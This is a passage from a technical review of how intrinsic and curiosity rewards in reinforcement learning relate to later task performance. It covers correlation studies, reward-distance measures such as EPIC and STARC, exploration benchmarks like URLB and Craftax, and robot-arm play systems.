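| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67, less strongly than entropy and information gain did. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may be a better guide than task rewards for building agents that behave like people. They also suggest that agents could explore effectively by optimising these simple measures.

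Within a game, every recording has the same length and the same fixed scorer, so the design avoids some of the problems described at the start.

### The agent that did nothing

The idle agent earned no task reward and had the lowest entropy in every game. One such point can produce a positive correlation even if the other agents show no pattern. Matusch and colleagues published the raw values, so it is easy to recalculate the correlations for input entropy without it:

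| | Task reward, all agents | Task reward, without the idle agent | Human similarity, all agents | Human similarity, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In Minecraft, the correlation with task reward was 0.98 across the five agents. The four that moved earned almost the same reward, between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, so nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between them and the agent that stood still.

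Six agents per game are too few to make any single number here reliable. Still, only Breakout keeps a clear link between entropy and task reward, and Breakout is the game where hitting more bricks also creates unfamiliar patterns. The idle agent belongs in the study because a useful measure should at least distinguish activity from inactivity, but that distinction doesn't help someone choose between two robots that both explore.

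The pooled correlations are also imprecise. If the 26 pairs were independent, the 0.54 for entropy would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2 to 0.8, and the 0.41 for empowerment with one of about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same methods recur across several games. So we can't tell from these data which of the three objectives tracks task reward best.

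### Coarse pictures and a change of sign

Shrinking a robot's 64-by-64 camera image to 8 by 8 can hide small movements. Each cell would average 64 pixels, so a block covering 20 of them might move without changing the picture's number. Turning the camera changes almost every cell, which is probably why the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain in Minecraft, as Matusch and colleagues also suspect. A robot waving its arm close to its camera would likely score well for the same reason.

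The result for information gain depends on whether repeated transitions count. The version above counts each distinct transition once. When Matusch and colleagues counted every repetition, the correlation with task reward fell from 0.49 to −0.44, and the correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36. They had a sensible reason to ignore repetitions, because more than 80 percent of the combinations of picture and action had only one successor, so an agent learns little from seeing the same transition again. But a researcher who had chosen in advance to count repetitions would have reported negative correlations instead of positive ones.

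The comparison with human play is more robust. With a different measure of similarity, the correlation between task reward and human play fell from 0.67 to 0.26, while entropy still correlated with human play at 0.77. However, Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the players had received, and people told to get a high score may explore differently from people told to look around.

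### Agents that were after something else

Most of these agents did not optimise the quantities they were scored on. The idle and random agents optimised nothing, and another agent optimised only the task reward. The four curious agents were rewarded for prediction error, which Matusch and colleagues treat as a form of input entropy. No agent optimised information gain or empowerment as calculated in the study.

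Each curiosity method ran both with and without the task reward, which gives seven pairs of agents across the four games. In five pairs, the agent with more input entropy earned less task reward. In Seaquest, for example, random network distillation alone reached an entropy of 17.0 and earned 0.14 per step, slightly less than random play. With the task reward added, its entropy was 15.7 and it earned 1.10 per step. In both Breakout pairs, the agent with more entropy earned more task reward.

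In these pairs, the agents with the most varied experience were often not the ones that did the task well. The pairs don't isolate the effect of entropy, though, because an agent that receives the task reward will tend to earn more of it.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people and agents in Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, builds tools, eats, drinks and fights. Some achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the player must collect enough wood before placing a table. The researchers analysed play from 26 children aged eight and over and 24 adults. Each person watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no score on the screen and no stated goal.

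Three kinds of agent trained for a million steps each, with 13 random starts per kind. NovelD received an intrinsic reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. APT used the nearest-neighbour entropy reward of Liu and Abbeel. The third agent received a task reward for achievements and for staying healthy. A fourth agent acted at random as a baseline.

Adults did better than the intrinsically motivated agents on all five of the study's exploration scores, which covered achievements, the depth and breadth of progress, and how much of the map a player visited. The agents needed over a hundred times as many interactions to reach a similar level. The agent with the task reward also beat the intrinsic agents on most scores, as expected, since most of the scores count the achievements it was rewarded for.

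Lidayan and colleagues then calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for each player. Among humans, entropy and empowerment correlated positively and significantly with the scores based on achievements, but information gain did not. Their explanation is that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect.

We would expect some of this correlation even if neither entropy nor empowerment helps people explore. Lidayan and colleagues described each state by what the player faces, what the player carries, and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. A player who makes a new tool enters a new state, so progress in the game raises entropy almost by definition.

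The other reason is the length of play, which ranged from 5 to 28 episodes because people could stop early. Entropy and empowerment were totals over all of a person's play and tended to grow with it, as did the number of achievements ever unlocked. Information gain was an average per step, which fell as play went on. Longer play alone could raise the correlations for entropy and empowerment and lower the one for information gain. The average number of achievements per episode depends less on length of play.

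The finding about information gain has also changed between versions of the work. Du, Kosoy and colleagues (2023), in *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that all three objectives correlated with success in both humans and intrinsically motivated agents. Another 2023 workshop version with the same title reported a significant correlation for information gain only in humans, and by the 2025 version that correlation was gone too. Entropy and empowerment correlated positively with success in humans in every version, so those results deserve more confidence.

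A reward can be only loosely tied to the quantity it is named after. APT was trained to increase entropy, but Lidayan and colleagues measured lower entropy for it than for the other trained agents. APT spread out over states in its own learned encoding, which evidently differed from the experimenters' description of the game. The agent trained on the task reward matched NovelD on entropy and empowerment, though it was rewarded for neither. Doing the tasks in Crafter leads to varied experience, so task success may increase entropy as much as entropy increases task success.

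Lidayan and colleagues also found a correlation that doesn't involve intrinsic reward. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, the share of remarks that stated a goal, such as wanting to mine something, correlated at 0.8 with achievements per episode. This exploratory result comes from a small sample, but it fits the idea that people explore by setting themselves tasks.

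### When the reward goes higher than before

Suppose someone saves five checkpoints of an arm's policy during training. Each checkpoint plays at the desk for the same length of time, and one fixed intrinsic reward scores all five. The numbers are invented:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Task completions | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The correlation between intrinsic return and task completions is 0.33 over all five checkpoints, but it is 0.98 over A, B and C and −0.96 over C, D and E. A researcher who stopped at C would see an almost perfect relationship. A straight line through A, B and C would predict about 14 completions at a return of 5, but the arm completes 4.

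This could easily happen on a real desk. An arm with a very low return probably isn't touching anything, so at first a higher return means more contact with the drawer and the blocks. Later, the arm might get more reward from throwing blocks than from opening the drawer and throw them more and more often, so that its return keeps rising while it completes fewer tasks.

By the definition given at the start, the intrinsic return predicts completions here, because in six of the ten pairs of checkpoints, the one with the higher return also has more completions. But training moves towards the highest return it can find, so the relationship among the highest returns matters far more than the average over all the runs. Formal definitions of reward hacking deal with reversals of this kind, in which a higher return goes with fewer completions.

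*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberately misleading reward, called Mirage, for a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Over episodes of random movement, the returns under the two rewards correlated at about 0.998, because random movement rarely reaches that spot. Agents trained on the true reward then got an average return of −5.2, while agents trained on Mirage got −30.4 when scored by the true reward.

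Mirage was designed to mislead, but maximising well-known intrinsic rewards can also go wrong. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. If the agent keeps the display on, it never gets that answer. The display shows random digits and colours and responds to button presses, but the agent already knows the rule behind it, so watching it teaches the agent nothing.

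An agent that inspects can do everything useful that the other agent can, since it could simulate the display readings from the known rule. Yet under a count-based reward for rare observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection if play lasts at least 64 steps. The same is true for rewards based on how surprising an observation is, and for long-run average empowerment, because the buttons influence the display. These policies are exactly optimal for those rewards, so skipping the inspection is not a failure of learning.

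Information gain does better here because it favours inspection whenever later rewards count for less than immediate ones. But a similar-looking reward can fail. Viteri and colleagues compare an agent that learns four unknown bits at once with one that learns three of them one at a time and never learns the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once changes them by 1.875. Learning each single bit changes them by 1, for a total reward of 3, so the agent prefers learning three bits to learning all four.

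These environments are small and artificial, and the proofs concern what the agent finds out, not whether it completes tasks. The proofs don't show how often a robot would face such a choice, but they do show that a better optimiser doesn't always make a curious agent a better explorer.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

If correlations between returns depend so much on which runs one has, it is tempting to compare the reward functions directly. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some score $\Phi$ given to states:

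$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the desk example, $\Phi$ could be how close the gripper is to the drawer handle. The shaped reward differs from the original reward at nearly every step, but the same policies are optimal.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison"), removes these harmless differences first. It replaces each reward with

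$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. A shaping term appears once in the transition's own reward and again, with the opposite sign, in these averages, so it cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

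Gleave and colleagues proved that when the EPIC distance between two rewards is small, a policy that is best for one loses little under the other, as long as the chosen transitions cover what both policies do. This condition matters because the distance depends on which transitions are chosen. With transitions from random movement, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. With a mixture of random and expert movement, some of which reached the mirage, it was 0.397.

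Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced STARC (standardised reward comparison), which also accounts for how the environment behaves. Suppose a sticky button works half the time. A reward of 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 for every press, so both rewards rank all policies alike. The STARC distance between them is zero, whereas the EPIC distance can be greater than zero. STARC averages each reward over the possible next states, removes shaping, scales the results to a common size, and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank every policy in that environment the same way. Skalse and colleagues also proved that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

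In small random environments with 32 states, a STARC distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to use in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it at 0.90, when the true value is 0. Their estimates still put the rewards they compared in the right order. Exact EPIC is similarly limited because it needs every possible transition, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out.

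A reward function can also produce good results in practice without being close to the reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that rewrite a reward function over several rounds. On two sets of simulated control tasks, the EPIC distance to the reference reward had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set and 0.08 on the other). The rewriting improved the trained policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference.

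### Why curiosity has no fixed distance from a task

Both measures assume that a reward is a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state, but most intrinsic rewards aren't. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$-th visit to a state, opening the drawer earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time, although the transition is the same. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) makes the same point about state entropy, inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation.

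Measuring the distance with the reward frozen at one moment would misrepresent how a curious agent behaves, because an agent that kept optimising a frozen bonus would return to the same rarely visited state forever. The distance would also be different if the reward were frozen an hour later.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues address this by including the changing part in the state. If the agent can see its visit counts, the bonus becomes a fixed function again, which made it easier to optimise in their experiments. This helps much less with measuring distances. A desk with 200 states, each with a recorded count from 0 to 9, has $10^{200}$ possible combinations of counts, and no set of recorded transitions could cover a meaningful share of them. Counts also never go down, so most of the random pairs of states that EPIC draws would be impossible transitions. For random network distillation,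 the state would have to include all the weights of a neural network.

State entropy has a further problem, even if nothing is learned. Suppose one policy keeps the arm on the left, another keeps it on the right, and a third tosses a coin at the start to choose between them. Under any fixed reward, the third policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it can't be better than both. But its state entropy is $\log 2$, about 0.69, while each of the others has an entropy of 0. No fixed reward on these states ranks the three policies as entropy does, so EPIC and STARC have no equivalent reward function to compare.

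A few of the rewards described earlier do fit. RaIR's regularity score depends only on where the blocks are, and SENSEI's interest score is a fixed function of the image once its network has been trained. A researcher could measure how far either score is from the reward for opening a drawer. In both systems, though, the arm also received a reward for ensemble disagreement, which changes throughout play.

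Even a valid distance would compare only how two rewards rank policies, while what matters for free play is whether a later policy can learn the task from the recorded data. An arm that rarely opens the drawer during play can still record everything a later policy needs to open it.

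## How well does free play prepare a robot for tasks set later?

In simulated walking and balancing, many agents are about as capable after free play as agents trained on the task itself. Robot arms have benefited less, and less consistently. After a million steps of play in a simulated kitchen, an arm could open the microwave every time, but no arm trained with any of 24 intrinsic rewards could open the hinged cabinet. Results also depend heavily on what the agent keeps from play and how it learns the task afterwards, sometimes more than on the intrinsic reward.

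### Three kinds of test

Suppose an arm has played at the desk for a million steps, and someone then asks it to open the drawer. In a zero-shot test, the arm must do this without collecting new experience, so this is the strictest test of what play provided. But a failure may also come from the planner or the task policy, as the stacking results with a perfect model showed.

In a few-shot test, the arm's world model can be wrong about the drawer at first, as long as it improves quickly during practice. Experimenters usually compare the arm with an agent that gets the same practice but has not played, and the result depends on how much practice they allow. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reports that agents prepared with the *Diversity is All You Need* method started slightly ahead of untrained agents on some benchmarks but soon lost their lead. Agents that had practised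 their own goals stayed ahead for up to a billion steps.

When curiosity is combined with a task reward, its apparent benefit can also depend on when the robot is tested. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated robot to follow commands such as "push red cube". After 60,000 rounds of training, the robot with curiosity carried out 85 percent of commands it had never practised, compared with 41 percent for the robot without it. After 120,000 rounds, the robot without curiosity reached 81 percent. Curiosity roughly halved the training time, but an experimenter who tested the robots only at 60,000 rounds would have thought it doubled what the robot could learn.

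In the third design, the agent learns the task offline from recordings of play relabelled with the task's reward, as in the tests of CEE-US and touch-driven play. This comes closest to measuring how useful the recordings are on their own, because the agent keeps neither the policy nor the world model it learned during play.

### When longer play did not help

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common few-shot test because earlier studies had used different tasks, learning algorithms and procedures. The benchmark simulates a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, and a Jaco arm with a three-fingered gripper. Each body has four tasks, which for the arm means reaching four different targets. An agent plays for up to two million steps and then trains on one task for 100,000. A score of 100 percent means the agent matches one that trained on the task for two million steps.

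Of the eight intrinsic rewards tested with the same learning algorithm, the best scored between 40 and 70 percent. When the agents received exact positions and joint angles, play gave most of them little advantage over an agent with random initial weights. Play helped more when the agents received camera images, probably because it had taught their networks to interpret the images. Even so, most methods scored well below their results with exact positions.

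Laskin and colleagues also saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps of play, and gave every copy the same amount of practice. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer play made no difference or worsened the results. They considered this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

These agents carried over their networks but not their recordings. Play had trained the policy to seek intrinsic reward and a second network, the critic, to estimate how much would follow. Neither was clearly useful for a task with a different reward. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with camera images and agents that also learned a world model. For the agents with world models, longer play improved average results for all three families of reward: curiosity, coverage of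 states, and distinguishable skills. The paper's final method scored 94 percent, compared with 39 percent for ensemble disagreement without a world model and 28 percent for an agent with a world model but no play.

Part of that gain did not come from play. Plan2Explore scored 77 percent when the agent kept all its networks. After the same kind of play, it scored 83 percent when the agent always discarded the critic and also discarded the policy for tasks with sparse rewards. A version with a new planner scored 89 percent. Rajeswar and colleagues discard the policy on the arm's tasks because the arm gets reward only near its target, and a policy that has learned to keep moving away from familiar positions may repeatedly carry the arm past the target. For the walking robots, whose rewards are dense, the same tendency to keep moving can be a good starting point.

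For the walker and the four-legged robot, curiosity and coverage rewards worked better than random actions and rewards for distinguishable skills, but for the arm they worked worse.

### What the recordings are worth

A second benchmark, ExORL, showed the same weakness in the arm's recordings. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected a million steps of play under each of URLB's eight intrinsic rewards and another million steps of random movement, then relabelled the recordings and trained policies offline. For reaching with the Jaco arm, policies trained on random movement did better than those trained on play under any of the intrinsic rewards. Yarats and colleagues explain that the arms driven by intrinsic rewards spent much of their time in positions outside the workspace, while the randomly moving arm kept its hand near where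 it started.

This result clearly shows that an arm can explore widely and still be poorly prepared for a later task. It is weaker evidence that random movement prepares robot arms well in general, because reaching a nearby target requires no contact. An arm that trembles near its starting position would probably collect very little data about drawers.

For the walker, the intrinsic rewards produced much better recordings than random movement. Yarats and colleagues also compared recordings from play with recordings from an agent that had trained only to stand. Across four tasks, policies trained on the play recordings scored 106 percent higher on average. The standing agent's recordings were good for standing but didn't transfer to walking, running or flipping. A mixture of the two containing only a quarter play recordings was nearly as good for the new tasks as play recordings alone. Someone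 who already has recordings of a robot doing one task might therefore need to add only a modest amount of play to make them useful for others.

When the experimenters increased the walker's recorded data from 100,000 to ten million steps, performance generally rose for every intrinsic reward and for random movement. Rewarding distinguishable skills worked best with little data, but rewarding prediction error using inverse-dynamics features worked best with a lot, so comparing the rewards at only one amount of data would have missed this change.

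The choice of offline learner also matters. Of the five that Yarats and colleagues tried, TD3, an ordinary algorithm that takes no special precautions for fixed data, did best on play. A variant that keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour did best on recordings of a task but struggled with play, because a curious robot's behaviour is seldom worth imitating, even though it contains useful information about the world.

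Researchers still use these recordings. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests its method on the ones that random network distillation produced, with 16 tasks for a walker, a running cheetah, a four-legged robot and a moving point, but none for a robot arm. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needed datasets of different quality but found no unambiguous way to measure quality, so it ranked them by how well policies trained offline on them had performed. Quality here means usefulness to one learner on certain tasks, which nobody could have determined from the recordings before training.

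This is because useful recordings have to cover the states that a good policy for the later task would visit, and during play nobody knows which states those are. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this condition and uses a method that spreads the agent's behaviour in every direction, without any knowledge of the tasks. This may be a bad idea on a real robot. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) warns that collecting data with random network distillation in a real setting could be slow, expensive or dangerous, so real datasets are likely to be smaller and less varied than simulated ones.

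### Twenty-four rewards and three world models

Keller and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. Nine concern curiosity, four concern entropy, and eleven concern competency, which includes empowerment and distinguishable skills. Each reward determines what the agent does during play but does not directly affect how the world model learns, so differences in results between rewards come from the experience the agent collects.

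The experiments combined the rewards with three ways of training a world model. The first trains the model to reconstruct the current observation, so the model has to retain much of its detail. The second trains it to predict an encoding of the next observation, and the third trains it to match its internal state to an encoding of the current observation. Reconstruction gave the best results overall, especially with curiosity and camera images. In the game described below, however, the competency rewards worked better with the other two methods than with reconstruction, so a ranking of rewards under one world model may not hold under another.

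In the first test, agents played for a million steps in each of 25 simulated control tasks, such as balancing and walking, and received exact measurements of their own bodies. Many then matched agents trained on the task, without having practiced it. The summary score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the tasks, so an agent could fail at up to six of the 25 and still score close to 100 percent.

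The second test used Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, with camera images and five million steps of play. The best agent scored only 51 percent as high as an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random play in physical control no longer did so. Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of the game, in which the player has to gather one thing to make another and remember what it has found. Images alone can't explain the drop, because the walking robot still did well with images when it used curiosity and entropy rewards.

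Competency rewards did badly with images in the walking tests too. Keller and colleagues suspect that mutual information is hard to estimate from such large inputs. Their experiment also puts skill discovery at a disadvantage. Methods of this kind usually carry the learned skills over to later tasks, but here the task policies never receive them. The experiment instead tests whether practising skills produces good experience for a world model.

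Small differences in a reward sometimes mattered more than the family it belonged to. In the few-shot tests, one version of the nearest-neighbour entropy reward lowered the average score across nine combinations of environment and world model by 1.7 percentage points. Proto-RL, which also rewards distance from the nearest neighbours but measures it in different learned features, raised the average by 25.8 points. Among the curiosity rewards, plain ensemble disagreement raised it by 19.8 points, and two more elaborate estimates of information gain raised it by 18.0 and 10.7.

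### The price of a head start

The largest gain in Craftax came from Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies two kinds of novelty. One measures how much a state differs from earlier states in the same episode, and the other is the error of random network distillation, which fades over the agent's lifetime. Because the first kind resets each episode, the agent can still get some reward for revisiting familiar places, which may help with the detachment problem. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, an agent that had first explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch.

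The agent without play needed about 3.1 million steps of practice to reach the level the other agent reached in about 0.5 million, so play appears to have made practice about six times as efficient. But counting the five million steps of play, the first task took 5.5 million steps with play and 3.1 million without it. If play saved as many steps on a second task, the totals would be 6.0 and 6.2 million, a small net saving. Keller and colleagues describe their efficiency figures as rough estimates, partly because they evaluated the two agents in slightly different ways. The calculation also treats steps of play and practice as equivalent, although a person might have to supervise a robot and reset the desk during practice, while play could run overnight.

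The result also depends on how long the agent trains in its world model's imagination before practice. Keller and colleagues trained task policies with 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates. For the walking robot with camera images, more updates improved both zero-shot performance and later adaptation. In Craftax, 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but made adaptation worse, and 500,000 made adaptation much worse without improving zero-shot performance further.

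This result concerns the task policy, not the intrinsic reward, which was no longer in use when practice began. The policy probably becomes committed to whatever an incomplete model predicts, and then explores too little in the real game. An agent can therefore seem better prepared than another in a zero-shot test but do worse in a few-shot test.

### An arm in a kitchen

Keller and colleagues report their only manipulation results in an appendix. A simulated Panda arm played for a million steps in RoboKitchen, a fixed kitchen scene with six tasks: moving the kettle, flipping the light switch, opening a sliding cabinet, opening a hinged cabinet, opening the microwave and turning a burner knob. An attempt counted as a success only if the object was in the right position at the end.

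Random network distillation led to 100 percent success with the microwave. No intrinsic reward led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to success with the burner, in 20 percent of attempts. The near-parity in walking and balancing doesn't extend to this kitchen. Legs and joints move whenever the robot does, so almost any activity gives a model data about walking, whereas the arm has to find each handle and knob separately.

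Every method failed on the hinged cabinet, and we can't tell why from the success rates alone. The cabinet may never have opened during play, which would leave the reward predictor without an example of success, or it may have opened too rarely for the world model to learn how. Someone would have to search the recordings to find out. The experimenters ran different groups of methods with different versions of their code, so they warn against using the kitchen results as a precise ranking.

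### Choosing tasks to practise

A robot that sets itself tasks may find handles and knobs sooner than one that waits for surprises. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a system, called RATs (Robotics Agent Teams). Its language models propose tasks, write Python programs to carry them out, check the results and try again after a failure. The language models don't change during play, but when a program works, the system saves the useful parts as functions in a skill library. It can call those functions later, when a person sets a task.

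At each round of play, the system scores several proposed tasks and picks the highest:

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{(o,s)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(o,s)+1}}}_{\text{novelty}} \;\times\; \underbrace{4\,\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}_{\text{learnability}}$$

Here $N(o,s)$ is the number of times the robot has tried skill $s$ on object $o$, and $\bar r$ is an estimate of how reliably the required skills work. Novelty is 1 for an untried pair and 0.5 after three attempts. Learnability is highest when the skills work half the time and zero when they always work or never do.

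Zhang and colleagues describe one choice of task from round 15 of play in MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated homes. The robot could see a cloth, a tissue box and a cabinet with a drawer. All the usable proposals were new, so the choice depended on learnability. Closing the drawer and pulling it further open scored 0.36 each, because the system rated the necessary skills 90 percent reliable. Putting the cloth in the drawer scored 0.19, because the library had no skill for it. Lifting the tissue box scored highest, at 0.6236.

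The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses. The system scores the skill using the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate, 0.193, which gives $4 \times 0.193 \times 0.807 \approx 0.62$. The robot then failed to lift the box four times in a row. By the system's estimate this was unsurprising, since four independent attempts with a 19 percent chance of success would all fail about 42 percent of the time. Using the lower end also makes it hard to tell a difficult skill from an unfamiliar one. A skill that worked on its only attempt would get an estimate of 0.21 and nearly the same score.

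The failures showed that the gripper was missing the centre of the box, and the system proposed a new function to correct this. An earlier failure with the drawer of a side table had led to two functions for choosing a grasp and a direction to pull. The robot later used them to pull a drawer during play and then to open a cabinet in the final tests, although a count of completed tasks would have scored the side table as zero.

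### Curious play against random play

To find out whether the score helps, Zhang and colleagues compared three libraries: one without play, one from 50 rounds of play on randomly sampled tasks, and one from 50 rounds on the highest-scoring tasks. They tested each library with a simple agent that writes and revises its own code, and with the full RATs system. The tests come from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with three groups of tasks. Each group has one version with swapped starting positions and another with changed tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

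| Agent and play | Object, positions | Object, task | Goal, positions | Goal, task | Spatial, positions | Spatial, task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no play | 27 | 31 | 29 | 16 | 13 | 23 | 23.2 |
| Simple, random play | 20 | 28 | 32 | 16 | 20 | 32 | 24.7 |
| Simple, curious play | 51 | 47 | 34 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 32.3 |
| Full, no play | 54 | 58 | 32 | 24 | 20 | 30 | 36.3 |
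| Full, random play | 54 | 46 | 34 | 44 | 24 | 28 | 38.3 |
| Full, curious play | 60 | 60 | 48 | 38 | 30 | 30 | 44.3 |

Curious play has the highest average with both agents. With the simple agent, its whole advantage over random play comes from the two object columns. Across the other four columns, random play averages 25 percent and curious play averages 24 percent. With the full system, the advantage is spread more evenly across the columns, though random play scores higher on changed goals and curious play only equals no play on changed spatial tasks.

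The full system's six-point lead is also uncertain. Each average behind it comes from 300 trials, and if the trials were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. The simple agent's lead of nearly eight points comes from 600 trials per library and is harder to attribute to chance. Neither calculation accounts for how much a library would change if the robot repeated its free play from the beginning.

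The full system without any play did better than the simple agent with the best library, so checking and retrying during the task helped more than play did. But play helped the simple agent more than extra attempts using the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues divided the computation used for play across the 60 test tasks and let the simple agent use it for additional attempts instead. Its success rate rose only from 23.2 to 26.0 percent, compared with 32.3 percent when it had the library from curious play.

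In MolmoSpaces, the simple agent's success at closing things rose from 36 to 62 percent after curious play, but its success at picking things up fell from 23 to 14 percent. The full system's success at picking things up also fell, from 45 to 37 percent. These drops are surprising because lifting was one of the two most common activities during play. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a saved skill can do harm when the agent applies it to an unsuitable task.

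Some of the skills transferred to other robots. With the LIBERO-PRO library, the simple agent's average in a third simulator rose from 40 to 49 percent, although handing an object from one arm to another became slightly less reliable. On a real arm, successes at picking up a cube or placing it in a bowl rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts, which could be luck. The improvement was clearer with the MolmoSpaces library on two other real tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer, where successes rose from 2 to 15 out of 60.

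The method depends on judging correctly whether a self-chosen task succeeded. The system tests the simulator's state where a suitable test exists, and otherwise may rely on a vision-language model's judgement of the images. A robot playing in a real kitchen couldn't use the first kind of check, because it has no simulator state. A task wrongly judged successful can put a faulty function into the library. The system hides functions that have been used at least ten times and succeeded in no more than a fifth of those uses, but those counts come from the same checks. The final test scores come from the simulators, so these misjudgements don't inflate them.

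### Play that people supply

*PlayPolicy* uses neither an intrinsic reward nor a list of self-chosen tasks. A person uses a robot hand to play with a cube for about 15 minutes, without trying to reach any particular position. A network learns to imitate this play and then continues it alone for hours, and recordings of the play are used to train a world model. When someone asks for a particular orientation of the cube, the network generates 1,024 short movement sequences and the world model predicts their results. The hand carries out the first part of the best sequence, and then the system plans again.

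In simulation, the cube started more than 90 degrees from its target, and the hand brought it within about 34 degrees (0.6 radians) in 91 percent of trials. Reinforcement learning on the task had no success with the same amount of interaction and needed about 490 times as much to reach a similar success rate.

The experiments also measured how often the imitation network reached the target without being given it. The network brought the cube within 34 degrees of the target in 37 percent of simulated trials and 38 percent of trials with a real hand. Rotating the real cube randomly at the same average speed reached that range in only 11 percent of trials. Handling a cube the way people do therefore completes many tasks by accident. Planning with the world model raised the real hand's success rate to 90 percent. *PlayPolicy* describes its hardware results as provisional.

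Play that visits many states can still lack variety in how it moves between them. The imitation network that *PlayPolicy* used turned the cube through 99 percent of the possible orientations and covered 84 percent of the possible transitions between them. A simpler network reached 88 percent of the orientations but only 55 percent of the transitions. Measuring state coverage alone would have greatly understated the difference between the two networks, which matters because a planner needs several ways to get from one orientation to another.

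The argument that human play works better than curiosity is still untested, because *PlayPolicy* does not compare its method with a robot hand driven by curiosity. The person also played with the same kind of object that the tests used, so much of the play's relevance to the tests came from the choice of a cube. Fifteen minutes with a cube would probably do little to prepare the hand for a drawer, whereas an arm driven by curiosity at a desk with a drawer might at least find it.

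## What would a good exploration reward be, and can a poor one be made harmless?

Designers of intrinsic rewards usually start from an idea of good exploration, such as seeking surprise or variety, and write a reward to match. They could instead start from what they want the agent to achieve and search for the reward that best produces it. In such searches, the best reward for an agent with limited abilities often differed from the measure its designer cared about. Some methods add an exploration bonus to a task reward without changing which behaviour is best in the end, but they help only an agent that has a task.

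### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward that an agent learns from and the score by which its designer judges it. They call the score fitness, because they also have evolution in mind as a designer. Take a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, and a distribution $p(M)$ over the environments the agent might face. When the agent learns in environment $M$ with reward $r$, it produces a history $h$ of everything that happened, and the fitness function $F$ gives that history a score. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected score:

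$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\bigl[F(h)\,\big|\,A, r, M\bigr]$$

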